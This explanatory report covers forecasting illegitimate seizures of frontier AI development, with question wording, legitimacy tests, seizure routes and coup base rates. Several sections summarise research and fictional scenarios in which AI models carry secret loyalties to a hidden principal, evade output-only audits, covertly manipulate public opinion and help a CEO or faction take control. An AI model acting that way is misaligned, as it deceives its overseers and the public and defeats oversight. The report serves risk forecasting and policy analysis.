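# Forecasting the Illegitimate Seizure of Frontier AI Development

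## What is being forecast and how to word the question

Forecasting the illegitimate seizure of frontier AI development means estimating how likely it is that someone will take control of the most advanced AI work without the right to do so. That someone could be a government, a group within a government, or a group within an AI company. The subject draws on political science, where researchers have spent decades counting coups and modelling when they occur, and on professional forecasting, where practitioners have learned to turn vague worries into questions with checkable answers. Nobody has recorded a clear case of such a seizure, so forecasters have to reason from similar events, and which events are similar enough to use depends on how the question is worded.

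### What there is to seize

Frontier AI capacity is what a group needs to build the most advanced AI systems: model weights, computing hardware, code and data, and staff. Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. Code and data let a developer train the next model, and the staff know how to make everything work together. These resources can change hands in different ways. A thief can copy weights without removing the owner's copy. Chips are kept in buildings, where officials with a court order or soldiers can seize them, while staff can resign.

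Few organisations hold all of this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, the developers that come up most often in this debate, all belong to American companies. China has its own cluster of private and quasi-private firms around Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, which The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes. Even fewer companies control the hardware. According to Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A developer that rents its hardware therefore depends on a third party. Before the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic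 model, Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials to a possible way round the model's safeguards.

The most ambitious motive for seizing frontier AI development is political power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how AI systems could do that work instead, and identifies loyal AI workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access to powerful capabilities as the dangers. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* makes the same point using the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak and whose leaders needed all of them to cooperate. Both arguments assume AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Other motives don't require such capable AI. An intelligence service may want a model that finds weaknesses in a rival's networks, as the US National Security Agency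 reportedly does with Anthropic's Mythos. A government may want to stop a release it thinks dangerous, and an executive may want to outlast a hostile board.

### The vocabulary

Powell and Thyne (2011) define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive. Most scholars use this definition, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. The Chilean armed forces' overthrow of President Salvador Allende in September 1973 is a clear example. The target must be the executive. Powell and Thyne do not count the Argentine military's action in 1959, which forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign, because Frondizi himself stayed in office.

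In a self-coup, a sitting leader illegally takes powers that belong to other institutions, or stays in office when legally required to leave. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru did this in April 1992, when he closed Congress with the army's support. Executive aggrandizement is slower and often formally legal, and it weakens the checks on a leader step by step. For example, after 2010 Hungary's governing party used its two-thirds majority in parliament to write a new constitution and enlarge the constitutional court.

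Nationalisation is the transfer, lawful or not, of a company's ownership or control to the state. Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947 by Act of Parliament and compensated the owners. A faction is a group inside a government, army or company that acts on its own behalf and beyond its authority. In February 1936, for example, a faction of junior Japanese officers occupied central Tokyo with some 1,400 soldiers.

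A seizure of frontier AI development can overlap with any of these or occur without them. It means gaining effective power to direct that development against the will of those who lawfully hold that power, whether or not ownership changes. If a president's aides took over an AI company while the president stayed in office, coup datasets would not record it.

A base rate is how often an event has happened among comparable cases in a given period, and the reference class is the set of cases chosen as comparable. The choice of class can matter more than any later step in the forecast. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, a little over three a year, but Hadshar observes that mature democracies almost never have them. A forecaster who uses "all countries" as the reference class for the United States will therefore start from a much higher base rate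 than one who uses "mature democracies", even if both calculate correctly.

An indicator is something observable that is more common before the event than at other times. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more common it is. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and a warning sign appears in 60% of the years before such events but in 20% of all other years. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Seeing the sign changes the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, which raises the chance to just under 3%. A good indicator can therefore nearly triple the estimate and still leave the event very unlikely.

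### When a seizure is illegitimate

A seizure counts as illegitimate if the takers lacked legal authority, defied a court or the legislature, or deceived those entitled to decide. Judging this requires checking whether a statute, a constitution or a company's charter gives the takers the power they use, and whether they obey a judge who rules against them. It also requires checking whether the legislature consented or, in a dispute inside a company, whether the owners or their board did, and whether the people entitled to decide knew what was going on.

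In easy cases all four answers agree. Many are not easy.

An insider's takeover of a company is illegitimate if the owners object, but a legislature can lawfully override owners' objections, as Parliament did with the coal mines. The distinction matters because open calls for nationalisation are now common. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposed in August 2026 that the two companies become national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for nationalisation without waiting for a failure. If Congress did either by statute and let those who lost out challenge it in court, it would be nationalisation, and possibly seizure in the sense used above, but not illegitimate.

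Legitimacy depends on whether someone acts against the legislature's expressed will, or without a power that only the legislature can give. The legislature's silence proves little by itself. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that when President Trump set up the force to coordinate AI policy in October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. That complaint may be fair, but the task force was given 120 days to write a report and has not taken control of anything.

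Takeovers that are legal on paper but coerced in practice are harder to classify. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* describes export controls that the administration placed on a leading AI company in 2026 with little or no justification, and a senior official's warning that it would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate". The essay calls this jawboning, where companies negotiate under threat of unspecified sanctions. Suppose a company in that position gives officials a say over which models it trains. The threat drew on a real legal power, no court has ruled because nobody sued, and the board voted in favour. The arrangement fails only the test of openness, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company agreed willingly or was coerced.

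A workable rule is to record such cases as coerced, and to call them illegitimate only if a court finds the threat unlawful. This will undercount the illegitimate ones, because AI companies need the government's help with chips, electricity and permits, so they have good reason not to sue it.

In a state without independent courts, forecasters can learn nothing from whether the government obeys judges, because no judge will rule against it. The Cairo Review expects that if Beijing wanted more control over its AI companies, it would use licensing, party officials inside the firm, the allocation of computing hardware and direct administrative instructions long before it expropriated anyone. Chinese courts are unlikely to block any of these measures. A more useful test of legitimacy is whether a takeover follows the state's own chain of command. If a faction of security officials took over a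 laboratory against the orders of the party leadership, they would be acting illegitimately by China's own rules. Some may hold that no takeover by an unelected government is ever legitimate, which is a serious position, but it would turn the forecast into a judgment of the regime, with the answer known in advance.

Openness is the weakest of the four, because a leader can announce on live television that he will ignore a court, while a classified order under a valid statute may be lawful. Lawfare made a related point about Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, warning that publishing a set of rules does not make the body that wrote them a legitimate authority. Secrecy is best treated as a reason to investigate further, and as decisive only when it deceived the people who had the right to decide.

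AI systems may also have to make these judgements. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes Anthropic's rule that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, even if Anthropic asks. A model following that rule would have to apply some version of the same tests mid-task, with far less information than a court has.

### Repairing a bad question

"Will the US nationalise AI?" is too vague to forecast because it has no date, names no company and does not define "nationalise". Mike Masnick's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (Techdirt, July 2026) applied the word to federal ownership stakes in private companies. The Cairo Review judged that same year that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation, though a "soft" kind was already under way. Two forecasters could have given opposite answers that summer, and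 both could have claimed to be right.

A forecasting question with a date and names can still be ambiguous. Traders in the market *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* put the chance at 23%. The market resolves based on "credible reports" that the government "assumes ownership or control", but it defines neither ownership nor control. Traders have to guess, for example, whether the market's creator would say the government controlled Anthropic while restricting access to Fable 5.

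*Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, is a much better attempt. It counts a nationalisation as "hard" if the federal government has majority ownership with voting rights, or comprehensive control, for instance if it appoints the executives, owns the research and is the only legal seller of the product. A "soft" nationalisation requires measures from at least two of three groups: governance, operations and finance. The rules cover successor companies, list the documents that settle the outcome, and count any hard nationalisation as a soft one too.

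The definition of "soft" nationalisation is still too broad. A duty to share technical research with federal agencies before publication, together with compulsory profit-sharing, would meet it, and few people would call that a takeover. The Manifold market's 78% for soft nationalisation of at least one frontier company before 2030 is therefore weak evidence about seizure. Its 47% for hard nationalisation is more relevant, but play-money prices on a question this far off deserve little weight. A related Metaculus question, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), had only two forecasters, who gave Google DeepMind a 3% chance of hard nationalisation, compared with 19% on Manifold.

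More importantly, neither Manifold market's rules mention legality, so a takeover by Act of Congress and one by armed men would settle them the same way. *Will the US government control the first AGI?*, an earlier forecasting project about artificial general intelligence (AI of broadly human ability), has the same gap, since even a lawful takeover would make its answer yes.

The repair is to split the question. For the first half, replace every loose word with something a stranger could check:

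> Between 12:00 a.m. Eastern Time on 1 January 2027 and 11:59 p.m. on 31 December 2029, will the US federal government hold, for at least seven consecutive days, more than half the voting rights in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or their parent companies, or the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive of any of them?

The exact clock times prevent arguments. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* also fixes its window to the minute. The seven-day requirement comes from Powell and Thyne's research on coups, which treats an attempt as successful if the plotters or their agents keep power for at least a week.

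The second half is conditional. If that happens, will a federal court rule by 31 December 2031 that the government lacked the authority? The forecast for an unlawful takeover is the product of the two probabilities. To use invented numbers, a 4% chance of a takeover and a 25% chance of such a ruling after one give a forecast of 1%. Splitting the question also shows where two people disagree, even if both arrive at 1%. One may think a takeover is likely but would almost certainly be lawful, while the other may think it is unlikely but would be unlawful if it happened.

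### A ladder of outcomes

The repaired question covers only one government and one kind of control. It would miss a seizure by a general, a cabinet faction or a chief executive acting against the board, as well as anything short of a takeover. A series of questions about increasingly severe outcomes covers these cases. Each question asks about the period from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029, which ends when the Manifold and Metaculus questions end so that the forecasts can be compared. Each also has a later date for settling the answer, because courts and investigators need time.

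| Rung | Threshold | Event by; settlement by | Source that settles it | If disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informal pressure | An official or faction asks a listed organisation to change who leads it, what it releases or whom it serves. It complies within 90 days, without a binding order. | 31 Dec 2029; 31 Mar 2030 | The request itself, on record: a public statement, message, testimony or company filing | No |
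| 2. Compelled access | A binding order gives someone access to unreleased models, weights or hardware, or a veto over release, despite the holder's recorded objection. For insiders: access that the board had refused. | 31 Dec 2029; 30 Jun 2030 | The order, a court filing or a company statement | No |
| 3. Transfer of control | Someone holds effective power over the organisation's most advanced AI development for seven consecutive days, against the will of its lawful holders. | 31 Dec 2029; 30 Jun 2030 | Company filings, official registers or court records; failing those, two independent news investigations | Panel |
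| 4. Transfer without lawful authority | Rung 3, plus a finding that the takers lacked authority or deceived those entitled to decide. | Transfer by 31 Dec 2029; finding by 31 Dec 2031 | A court ruling, preliminary rulings included; without independent courts, a written order from the body that outranks the takers | Latest ruling in force; panel if there is none |
| 5. Defiance of a court | The takers keep control for seven days after a court orders them to give it up, with no stay from a higher court. | 31 Dec 2029; 30 Jun 2030 | The court's docket and evidence of non-compliance | Panel; a later reversal on appeal does not change the answer |

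A yes on any rung counts as a yes on every rung below it, so a forecaster's probability for a rung should never be higher than for the rungs below it. If a forecaster gives rung 4 a higher probability than rung 3, a reader can spot the mistake without knowing anything about politics.

Events in 2026 offer a test of the lower rungs. On 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, having removed him earlier that month. Nvidia announced that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident, on that basis, that his return posed no national security risk. Five days earlier, the board's chair had ruled out his return (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*). President Trump then praised the decision in a post quoted in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (CityNews,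 2026).

This case does not reach rung 1 under the wording in the table, because nothing public shows that an official asked for the reinstatement. The board may have wanted only to know whether the government saw a security risk. If a request came to light later, the answer would change. The case would already count under a looser wording that required only government contact followed by a reversal. It also shows a gap in the list of organisations, since Nvidia makes chips and is not one of the laboratories. Hardware suppliers should have their own row, so that a dispute over a chipmaker does not settle a question about an AI developer.

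Rung 2 has a nearer precedent in the restriction on Fable 5. The government directed it, though Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify it. Whether the restriction would count depends on whether the government issued a binding order, and the details remain classified or in dispute. The executive order of June 2026, which offers AI companies a 30-day route for giving the government early access to new models, does not qualify because it is voluntary, though some executives reportedly now feel that officials expect them to use it. For Chinese companies, the two lowest rungs describe something close to ordinary administration, so a yes on either would give little warning. The top three rungs have no comparable precedent anywhere yet.

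### The model question and its rules

Rung 4 supplies the question to which the rest of a forecaster's work leads:

> Between 12:00 a.m. Eastern Time on 1 January 2027 and 11:59 p.m. on 31 December 2029, will any person or group hold effective power to direct a listed organisation's most advanced AI development for at least seven consecutive days, without lawful authority and against the will of those who lawfully held that power?

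Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. The right test of "effective power" is therefore who prevails when the lawful holder objects. The takers meet this test if any one of the following is true: (1) they appoint and dismiss the person who runs the development; (2) they hold the weights, shut the lawful holders out of them and decide how the model changes; or (3) they decide what happens on more than half of the organisation's training hardware. A stolen copy of the weights does not count by itself, because the owner still directs its own work.

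The list of organisations starts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI and has to allow additions. Manifold's rules admit other companies by fixed thresholds, such as having a model that cost more than $10 million to train, but these become outdated as costs rise every year. *Long list of AI questions* defines a leading laboratory as one that, within the past two years, has carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time, so its threshold rises with the largest runs. A factor of ten would keep the list shorter. Manifold also counts successors that inherit most of the staff and intellectual property, a rule worth copying because a seizure might well begin with a reorganisation.

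Manifold's market allows 30 extra days for unclear cases and then settles them as no. That is tolerable for the two lowest rungs, where events are frequent and a few errors have little effect. It would do real damage on the higher rungs, because the most likely seizure is probably one clever enough that people can dispute whether it counts, and lawsuits last longer than a month. A default of no would reward forecasters for ignoring the cases that matter.

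*Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a group that agrees to make a considered judgement when the facts alone don't settle the answer. Five people would be enough. They should be chosen before the window opens, and none should work for a listed organisation or a government. If three vote yes and two vote no, the question can resolve at 60%, which standard scoring methods can handle. For countries without independent courts, the council would also decide which body outranks the takers. It should publish that decision at the start, before anyone knows whom it will favour.

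### Seizures that nobody sees

Powell and Thyne count only overt attempts, which is sensible for coups because it is hard to remove a president without anyone noticing. But control of an AI company could be seized secretly. Forethought describes how a chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could have it build secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve one person or group, into the next generation of models without any other human knowing. That generation could then pass them on. The board would still meet and the share register would be unchanged. Without a finding by 31 December 2031, the model question would wrongly settle as no.

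Better wording cannot fix this, because a question can settle only on what people know. It needs a companion with a later date:

> By 31 December 2034, will a court, an official inquiry or two independent technical audits have found that a covert seizure of a listed organisation's AI development was in progress at any time between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029?

The audits would have to rely on physical or digital evidence, such as training data, code or access logs, because a model's odd behaviour has many innocent explanations. The companion question also covers secret threats and classified orders, which often become public years later through lawsuits and memoirs.

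The forecast for the companion question should be lower than the chance that a covert seizure takes place. Suppose a forecaster gives a covert seizure a 2% chance and thinks investigators would have a 30% chance of uncovering one by the end of 2034. Ignoring false alarms, the forecast for the companion question is 2% times 30%, or 0.6%. Now suppose 2034 ends and nobody has found a seizure. The forecaster had given a 1.4% chance to a seizure that stayed hidden and a 98% chance to no seizure, so the estimate that one happened falls from 2% to about 1.4%, a drop of less than a third after five years. If better auditing raised the chance of discovery to 90%, finding nothing would lower the estimate to about 0.2%.

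## The routes by which control could be taken

Someone could seize frontier AI development in four main ways. A head of government could coerce a company, or a faction in the army or security services could take over a project that the state runs or depends on. Inside a company, the leader or a small group of employees could use the AI for personal ends. Each route requires a series of steps, so a forecaster can give each step a probability and watch for it.

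Suppose a route has four steps. A forecaster gives the first a 50% chance and the others 20%, 30% and 40%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole route is the product, 1.2%. If the first step happens, the estimate rises to 2.4%, and if the second does too, it rises to 12%. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, reasons similarly about the United States in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

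The method gives the wrong probability if the forecaster treats the steps as independent, because a leader who has defied one court is more likely to defy the next. It also gives the wrong probability if a supposedly necessary step can be bypassed. And it helps only with steps the forecaster can see. If the first two steps in this example happen in secret, an insider who knows about them would estimate 12%, while everyone else would still estimate 1.2%.

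### Why plotters have needed other people

Davidson's account of coups draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince the army that they have already won, for example by capturing the radio station and announcing that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts them, a tenth of the army can prevail over the rest. In a mature democracy, the same logic works against plotters, because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. Plotters who win still have to run the country. Davidson told AXRP that after one military coup in Ghana, discontent spread so widely that the new rulers handed power back to a more democratic government.

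Every accomplice might expose the plot. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, a plot with 50 accomplices has a 92% chance of exposure and a plot with three has a 14% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why it would matter if AI could replace accomplices. The three dangers that Forethought identifies each involve a different way AI could do this.

A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey the leader alone. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd and civil servants may leak an illegal order, but these systems would do neither. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, an army facing a rival power rushes to deploy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. Davidson is not confident that the US Constitution, read line by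 line, would forbid a robot army loyal to the president. He also thinks that 10% of the systems being loyal would be enough to seize power if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

With secret loyalties, a person seizing control would not have to persuade anyone that the systems should obey them. An army would buy systems that it believed were its own, and their hidden principal (the person they really serve) could call on them later. Some early evidence suggests this is possible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that researchers can already train demonstration versions of these loyalties into models with public weights, and that they evade audits in which the tester sees only the model's answers. It also mentions a widely used model that consulted one particular person's views before answering some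 politically sensitive questions. Both findings are far from showing a model that waits for years and then helps to overthrow a government.

With exclusive access to the best models, plotters would no longer need human strategists, lawyers and hackers, and their opponents would have only weaker models to help them. Forethought expects access to narrow as training costs rise, governments merge projects, and companies withhold dangerous models from the public and even from most of their own staff. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public because it judged the model too dangerous to release. The forum post *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argued that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. That is plausible, though replacing a government is much harder than disrupting one.

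The three dangers reinforce one another. For example, engineers who would have objected to a secret loyalty can't object once obedient AI systems have replaced them, and a leader with exclusive access to the best model can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

Forethought studies the takeover of a country. Taking over AI development requires less and would often happen first, so the routes below go only as far as control of AI development.

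### Coercion by a head of government

A head of government who wants to direct a company's AI work has to make a threat or give an order strong enough that the company gives in, and enough of its researchers have to stay to continue the work. The leader then has to keep control without lawful authority, which can happen if courts and legislators act too slowly or if the leader ignores them.

Davidson thinks heads of state have an advantage over companies because they can act in plain sight. A president can openly argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief and fight opponents over it, which leaves no secret to discover. This argument is more convincing for the late stages of a takeover than for the beginning. Officials can threaten a company in private, and the company may keep quiet about it, so outsiders might see only that it had changed course.

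A company has exclusive access to its own models from the start, while a head of state would have to interfere deeply in its work to get the same access. The staff could also resist by resigning. As long as people do much of the research, mass resignations would leave the government with weights and hardware but few people who could build the next model. Staff will have less of this leverage as AI does more of the research.

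Davidson considers China and Russia at very high risk of an AI-enabled executive coup because their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power. Few such coups there would count as illegitimate seizures under the chain-of-command test proposed earlier for states without independent courts.

### A faction inside the state

A faction within the state can take over a frontier AI project only if the state runs the project or depends heavily on it. The few officials involved need access that their colleagues and overseers lack. They must use that access to seize the project against orders and keep the rest of the state from intervening.

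Forethought illustrates this with a fictional Project Prometheus, which puts all American frontier AI under one authority in 2030. Its director gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and orders them to build a secret loyalty into everything they design. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House. In another Forethought scenario, which follows Singh's logic more closely, most of the army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few officers tamper with it so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support.

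In both stories the opportunity arises because the state relies on a single project or supplier. Outsiders can watch for such reliance, since merging AI projects takes budgets, contracts and probably legislation. It has barely begun in the United States, where government agencies use frontier models but private companies build them. Access is much harder to track because clearance lists are secret. The takeover itself could be obvious, with soldiers outside a data centre on the news within hours, or invisible, with an official quietly redirecting a classified project.

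People other than officials could also take control of military AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that foreign enemies could do so, as could employees of the companies that build it.

### A company's leader

Companies have rarely staged coups. Davidson's example of one that did is the "banana republic", where an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a much poorer country. He knows of no weapons manufacturer that has seized power with its own weapons, and he thinks this is because weapons need soldiers and armies buy from several suppliers. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and if one AI company pulled far enough ahead, its models might design all of these weapons.

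Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (AI Futures Project, October 2025) is a fictional scenario set at OpenBrain, an American company where AI does most of the software research by July 2027. The chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has a private version of the company's model that refuses nothing and keeps no logs, and he asks it whether it could make future models secretly loyal to him. In August he gets the remaining access he needs from a few compliant employees and tells the model to go ahead.

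The president then sets up an oversight committee, which takes away the chief executive's special access. By then the next model is already loyal to the chief executive, and it passes this loyalty on to its successor. In 2028 the government hands rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals insist on auditing OpenBrain's model but don't detect the loyalty. The model spreads through the economy, the government and the army, and quietly improves the chief executive's public image. A politician close to him wins the presidency, and the chief executive ends up holding the real power without a military coup.

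The seizure is complete by the end of 2027 by the standard of the model question, because the chief executive has deceived the people entitled to decide and the company's AI serves him however they vote. Later events concern how he uses that control. A forecast about control of AI development therefore depends on fewer steps than a forecast about dictatorship.

The scenario still depends on several conditions all holding. Developers must be able to give a model the goals they intend, while nobody can reliably check what goals a model has. One company must have a clear lead, and its chief executive must be willing. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the chief executive couldn't reliably check the model's goals either, so he couldn't be sure it was loyal to him. An AI that serves him would look the same from the outside as one that is using him and will later turn on him.

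Davidson is less sure that this would deter anyone. He told AXRP that a company could hold some tests out of the model's training, and that an executive who has already accepted the risk of releasing a model may not think a secret loyalty adds much to that risk. But he conceded that a plotter would want to deploy the model in the army faster than rivals deployed theirs, and that an executive who feared losing control of AI would hesitate to do that.

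Some readers of Kastner's scenario doubted its account of the chief executive's political rise. One guessed that slanted news feeds and quiet sabotage of rivals could multiply the odds of such a rise by no more than about ten. That would raise a 0.1% chance to only about 1%. It would raise a 10% chance to 53%, but a chief executive who started with that chance was dangerous even without a loyal AI. Others pointed out that influencing large groups is different from getting a particular person to make a particular decision. Defenders replied that the fictional AI is far better at politics than any human, that it works through millions of copies, and that the chief executive starts out powerful and admired. The two sides disagree about how much political skill of that kind could achieve, which nobody has observed. But their disagreement concerns only the second half of the story, because the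 chief executive could take over the AI itself without any support from voters.

Davidson also has doubts about the military side. He doesn't expect a general-purpose model to command drones directly. It would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems, which run different equipment and interact in complicated ways, and ensure that the same few people could control them all. Military contractors might notice flaws in the designs, and armies already look for foreign tampering. He concludes that this might be impossible. A company also has to worry that someone could test its stored weights five years later, using methods that nobody has invented yet.

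*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds some reasons to think defenders have the advantage. A human plotter would probably have to instruct an AI system in plain language, and a company can monitor those instructions. The list of people a model might secretly serve is short, with perhaps 25 high-priority names. Different companies' models are unlikely to share a secret loyalty, so a government can use them to check one another. Kastner's story removes the most important of these advantages, since the chief executive uses a model without logs and rival companies' models are too weak to audit it. According to the essay itself, one company will more likely than not pull ahead of all the others, which would make cross-checking much less useful.

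### A smaller group of insiders

Employees below the executives could attempt the same thing. Several people with the right access would have to work together to change the company's models without the executives noticing, and then stay undiscovered. They would also have to turn that hidden influence into control, which is harder for them because the executives can dismiss them.

According to *AI Integrity* (2026), senior leaders can often override security controls and explain away unusual access, while junior researchers work directly with training data and weights and attract less attention. The paper rates insiders as moderately likely to attack a model's integrity and foreign states as the most likely attackers. These groups overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an individual researcher probably could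 not install a secret loyalty without a great deal of help from AI. This route may therefore also be unavailable until AI does much of the research.

Davidson thinks the best-placed group would include both the people who shape a model's behaviour and the people who test it. It is unclear whether a group would do better than a lone executive. The AI Futures Project points out that more members bring more access and leave fewer colleagues to raise the alarm, though capable AI might make the extra members unnecessary. Each additional member might also reveal the plot. Outsiders would most likely learn of such a plot through a dismissal or a prosecution after it had failed.

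### Power without a takeover

Power over AI could also become concentrated without anyone seizing it. Hadshar described one such scenario to 80,000 Hours, in which the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties pick the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards people who approve of the technology companies that run the systems. Hardly anyone has a job, and voters choose whoever offers the best handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

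Hadshar expects wealth and confusion to matter as much as any plot. People have some power today because they can withhold their labour from those who need it, and they would lose that power if AI could do all valuable work. Events might also move too fast for people to understand, or the powerful might deliberately mislead them. In Qureshi's highlights from the interview, Hadshar argues that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed and may not work at the speed of AI. She accepts that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome and would try to stop it, but fears that they might not notice in time. She would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI never improved beyond its current level.

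Hadshar thinks seizures still matter even if change is gradual. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, she notes that it is difficult to end up with one person in charge without a power grab, although the early stages of one may look like a gradual erosion of checks and balances.

The model question would resolve as no in the America Hadshar describes, because nobody took anything against a lawful holder's will. Forecasters who worry about that outcome need separate questions about who makes the important decisions and whether anyone can overrule them.

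### What an outsider could see

The routes also affect one another. Hadshar warns that audits for secret loyalties may prevent a company from staging a coup but also weaken it as a check on an abusive government, and that government oversight of companies can do the reverse. A forecaster who lowers the probability of one route should therefore ask whether another has become more likely.

| Route | Step | What an outsider could see |
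|---|---|---|
| Head of government coerces a company | The leader decides to direct the company's AI work | Often visible in speeches, draft orders and leaks |
| | The government makes a threat or issues an order | Orders and lawsuits; private threats stay hidden |
| | The company gives in and enough staff stay | A change of policy or leadership, few resignations; the reason may stay hidden |
| | The leader keeps control without lawful authority | Court rulings, votes in the legislature and open defiance |
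| Faction takes over a state project | The state runs a frontier project or depends on one | Budgets, contracts and legislation |
| | A few officials gain access that others lack | Almost nothing, because clearances are secret |
| | They take over the project against orders | Soldiers at a site, but not a quiet change of instructions |
| | The rest of the state fails to stop them | Visible within hours if the takeover is open |
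| Company leader turns AI to personal ends | AI does enough of the research to replace accomplices | Company statements and staff numbers, which are only rough guides |
| | The leader gains access that nobody monitors | Nothing, unless an employee speaks out |
| | The leader makes the models serve personal ends | Nothing at the time |
| | Tests find nothing and later models inherit the loyalty | A clean audit, which an honest company would also have |
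| Smaller group of insiders | Employees with the right access agree to act together | Nothing |
| | They change the models without the executives noticing | Nothing at the time |
| | Nobody talks and no investigator finds them | Nothing; a failure may lead to dismissals or prosecutions |
| | They turn hidden influence into control | A leadership dispute that may look like ordinary office politics |

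## Base rates from coups, self-coups and nationalisations

Outsiders would be unable to see many of the steps on these routes, so a forecaster needs a starting probability that doesn't depend on seeing them, such as a base rate. Base rates are usually given per country-year, meaning one country observed for one year, so ten events in 1,000 country-years is a rate of 1% a year.

A faction's takeover of a state project resembles a military coup. Coercion by a head of government resembles a self-coup or an expropriation, in which a government takes a company from its owners. These records contain no good counterpart to a chief executive who secretly uses a company's models for personal ends, so base rates help least with that route.

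### What the coup datasets count

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 possible coups. Many entries lacked a full date, and matching these to dated entries left 1,259 alleged coups to check. Powell and Thyne rejected nearly two-thirds of them and added seven cases that the earlier lists had missed. This gave 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded.

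The dataset excludes 171 events for lack of evidence that anything had happened, and 167 because nobody had openly tried to take power. It also excludes 52 power grabs by sitting leaders and 46 episodes that did not threaten the chief executive. Those 98 events are more relevant to AI than most of the coups it includes, because someone can take over an AI company without removing a president.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois covers a broader range of events, including self-coups and coups by rebels. Its latest version lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. It averages 5.8 successful coups a year, compared with 3.7 in Powell and Thyne's original data, though the two datasets cover different periods.

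Powell and Thyne left out conspiracies because the press often misses them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. AI forecasters will face the same problem. A company that dismisses a researcher for plotting to tamper with a model may be telling the truth or getting rid of a critic. But a dataset that excludes conspiracies contains little information about plots that fail before anyone acts, and most insider plots in a company would probably fail at that stage.

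Historical counts also keep changing. An earlier version of the Cline Center's dataset had 1,000 events up to 2023. According to the Cline Center's version log, 113 of the 161 events added since then came from re-examining other researchers' lists, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had discarded. A forecaster who updated the base rate between versions might think coups had become more common, when researchers had mostly reclassified old events.

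*Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced a third dataset, Colpus, which records who carried out each coup, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime. These details help a forecaster pick out the relevant cases. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) found that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, with high-ranking officers the largest group, and civilians only a few. A rate for all coups is therefore mainly a rate for coups by soldiers, and presidential aides and company executives don't command soldiers.

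### How the rate has changed

Coups were most common in the mid-1960s. Powell and Thyne count 12 successful coups in 1963 and 12 in 1966, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. *Population Age Structure and the Vulnerability of States to Coups d’État* (Cincotta, 2023) found that the risk of a successful coup dropped sharply after the Cold War in countries with young and old populations alike. *Taking stock of the risk of coups d’etat in 2017*, a post on the forecasting blog Predictive Heuristics, used Powell and Thyne's data and found only two to four attempts a year worldwide in the fifteen years before 2017. In 2016 there was one attempt, in Turkey.

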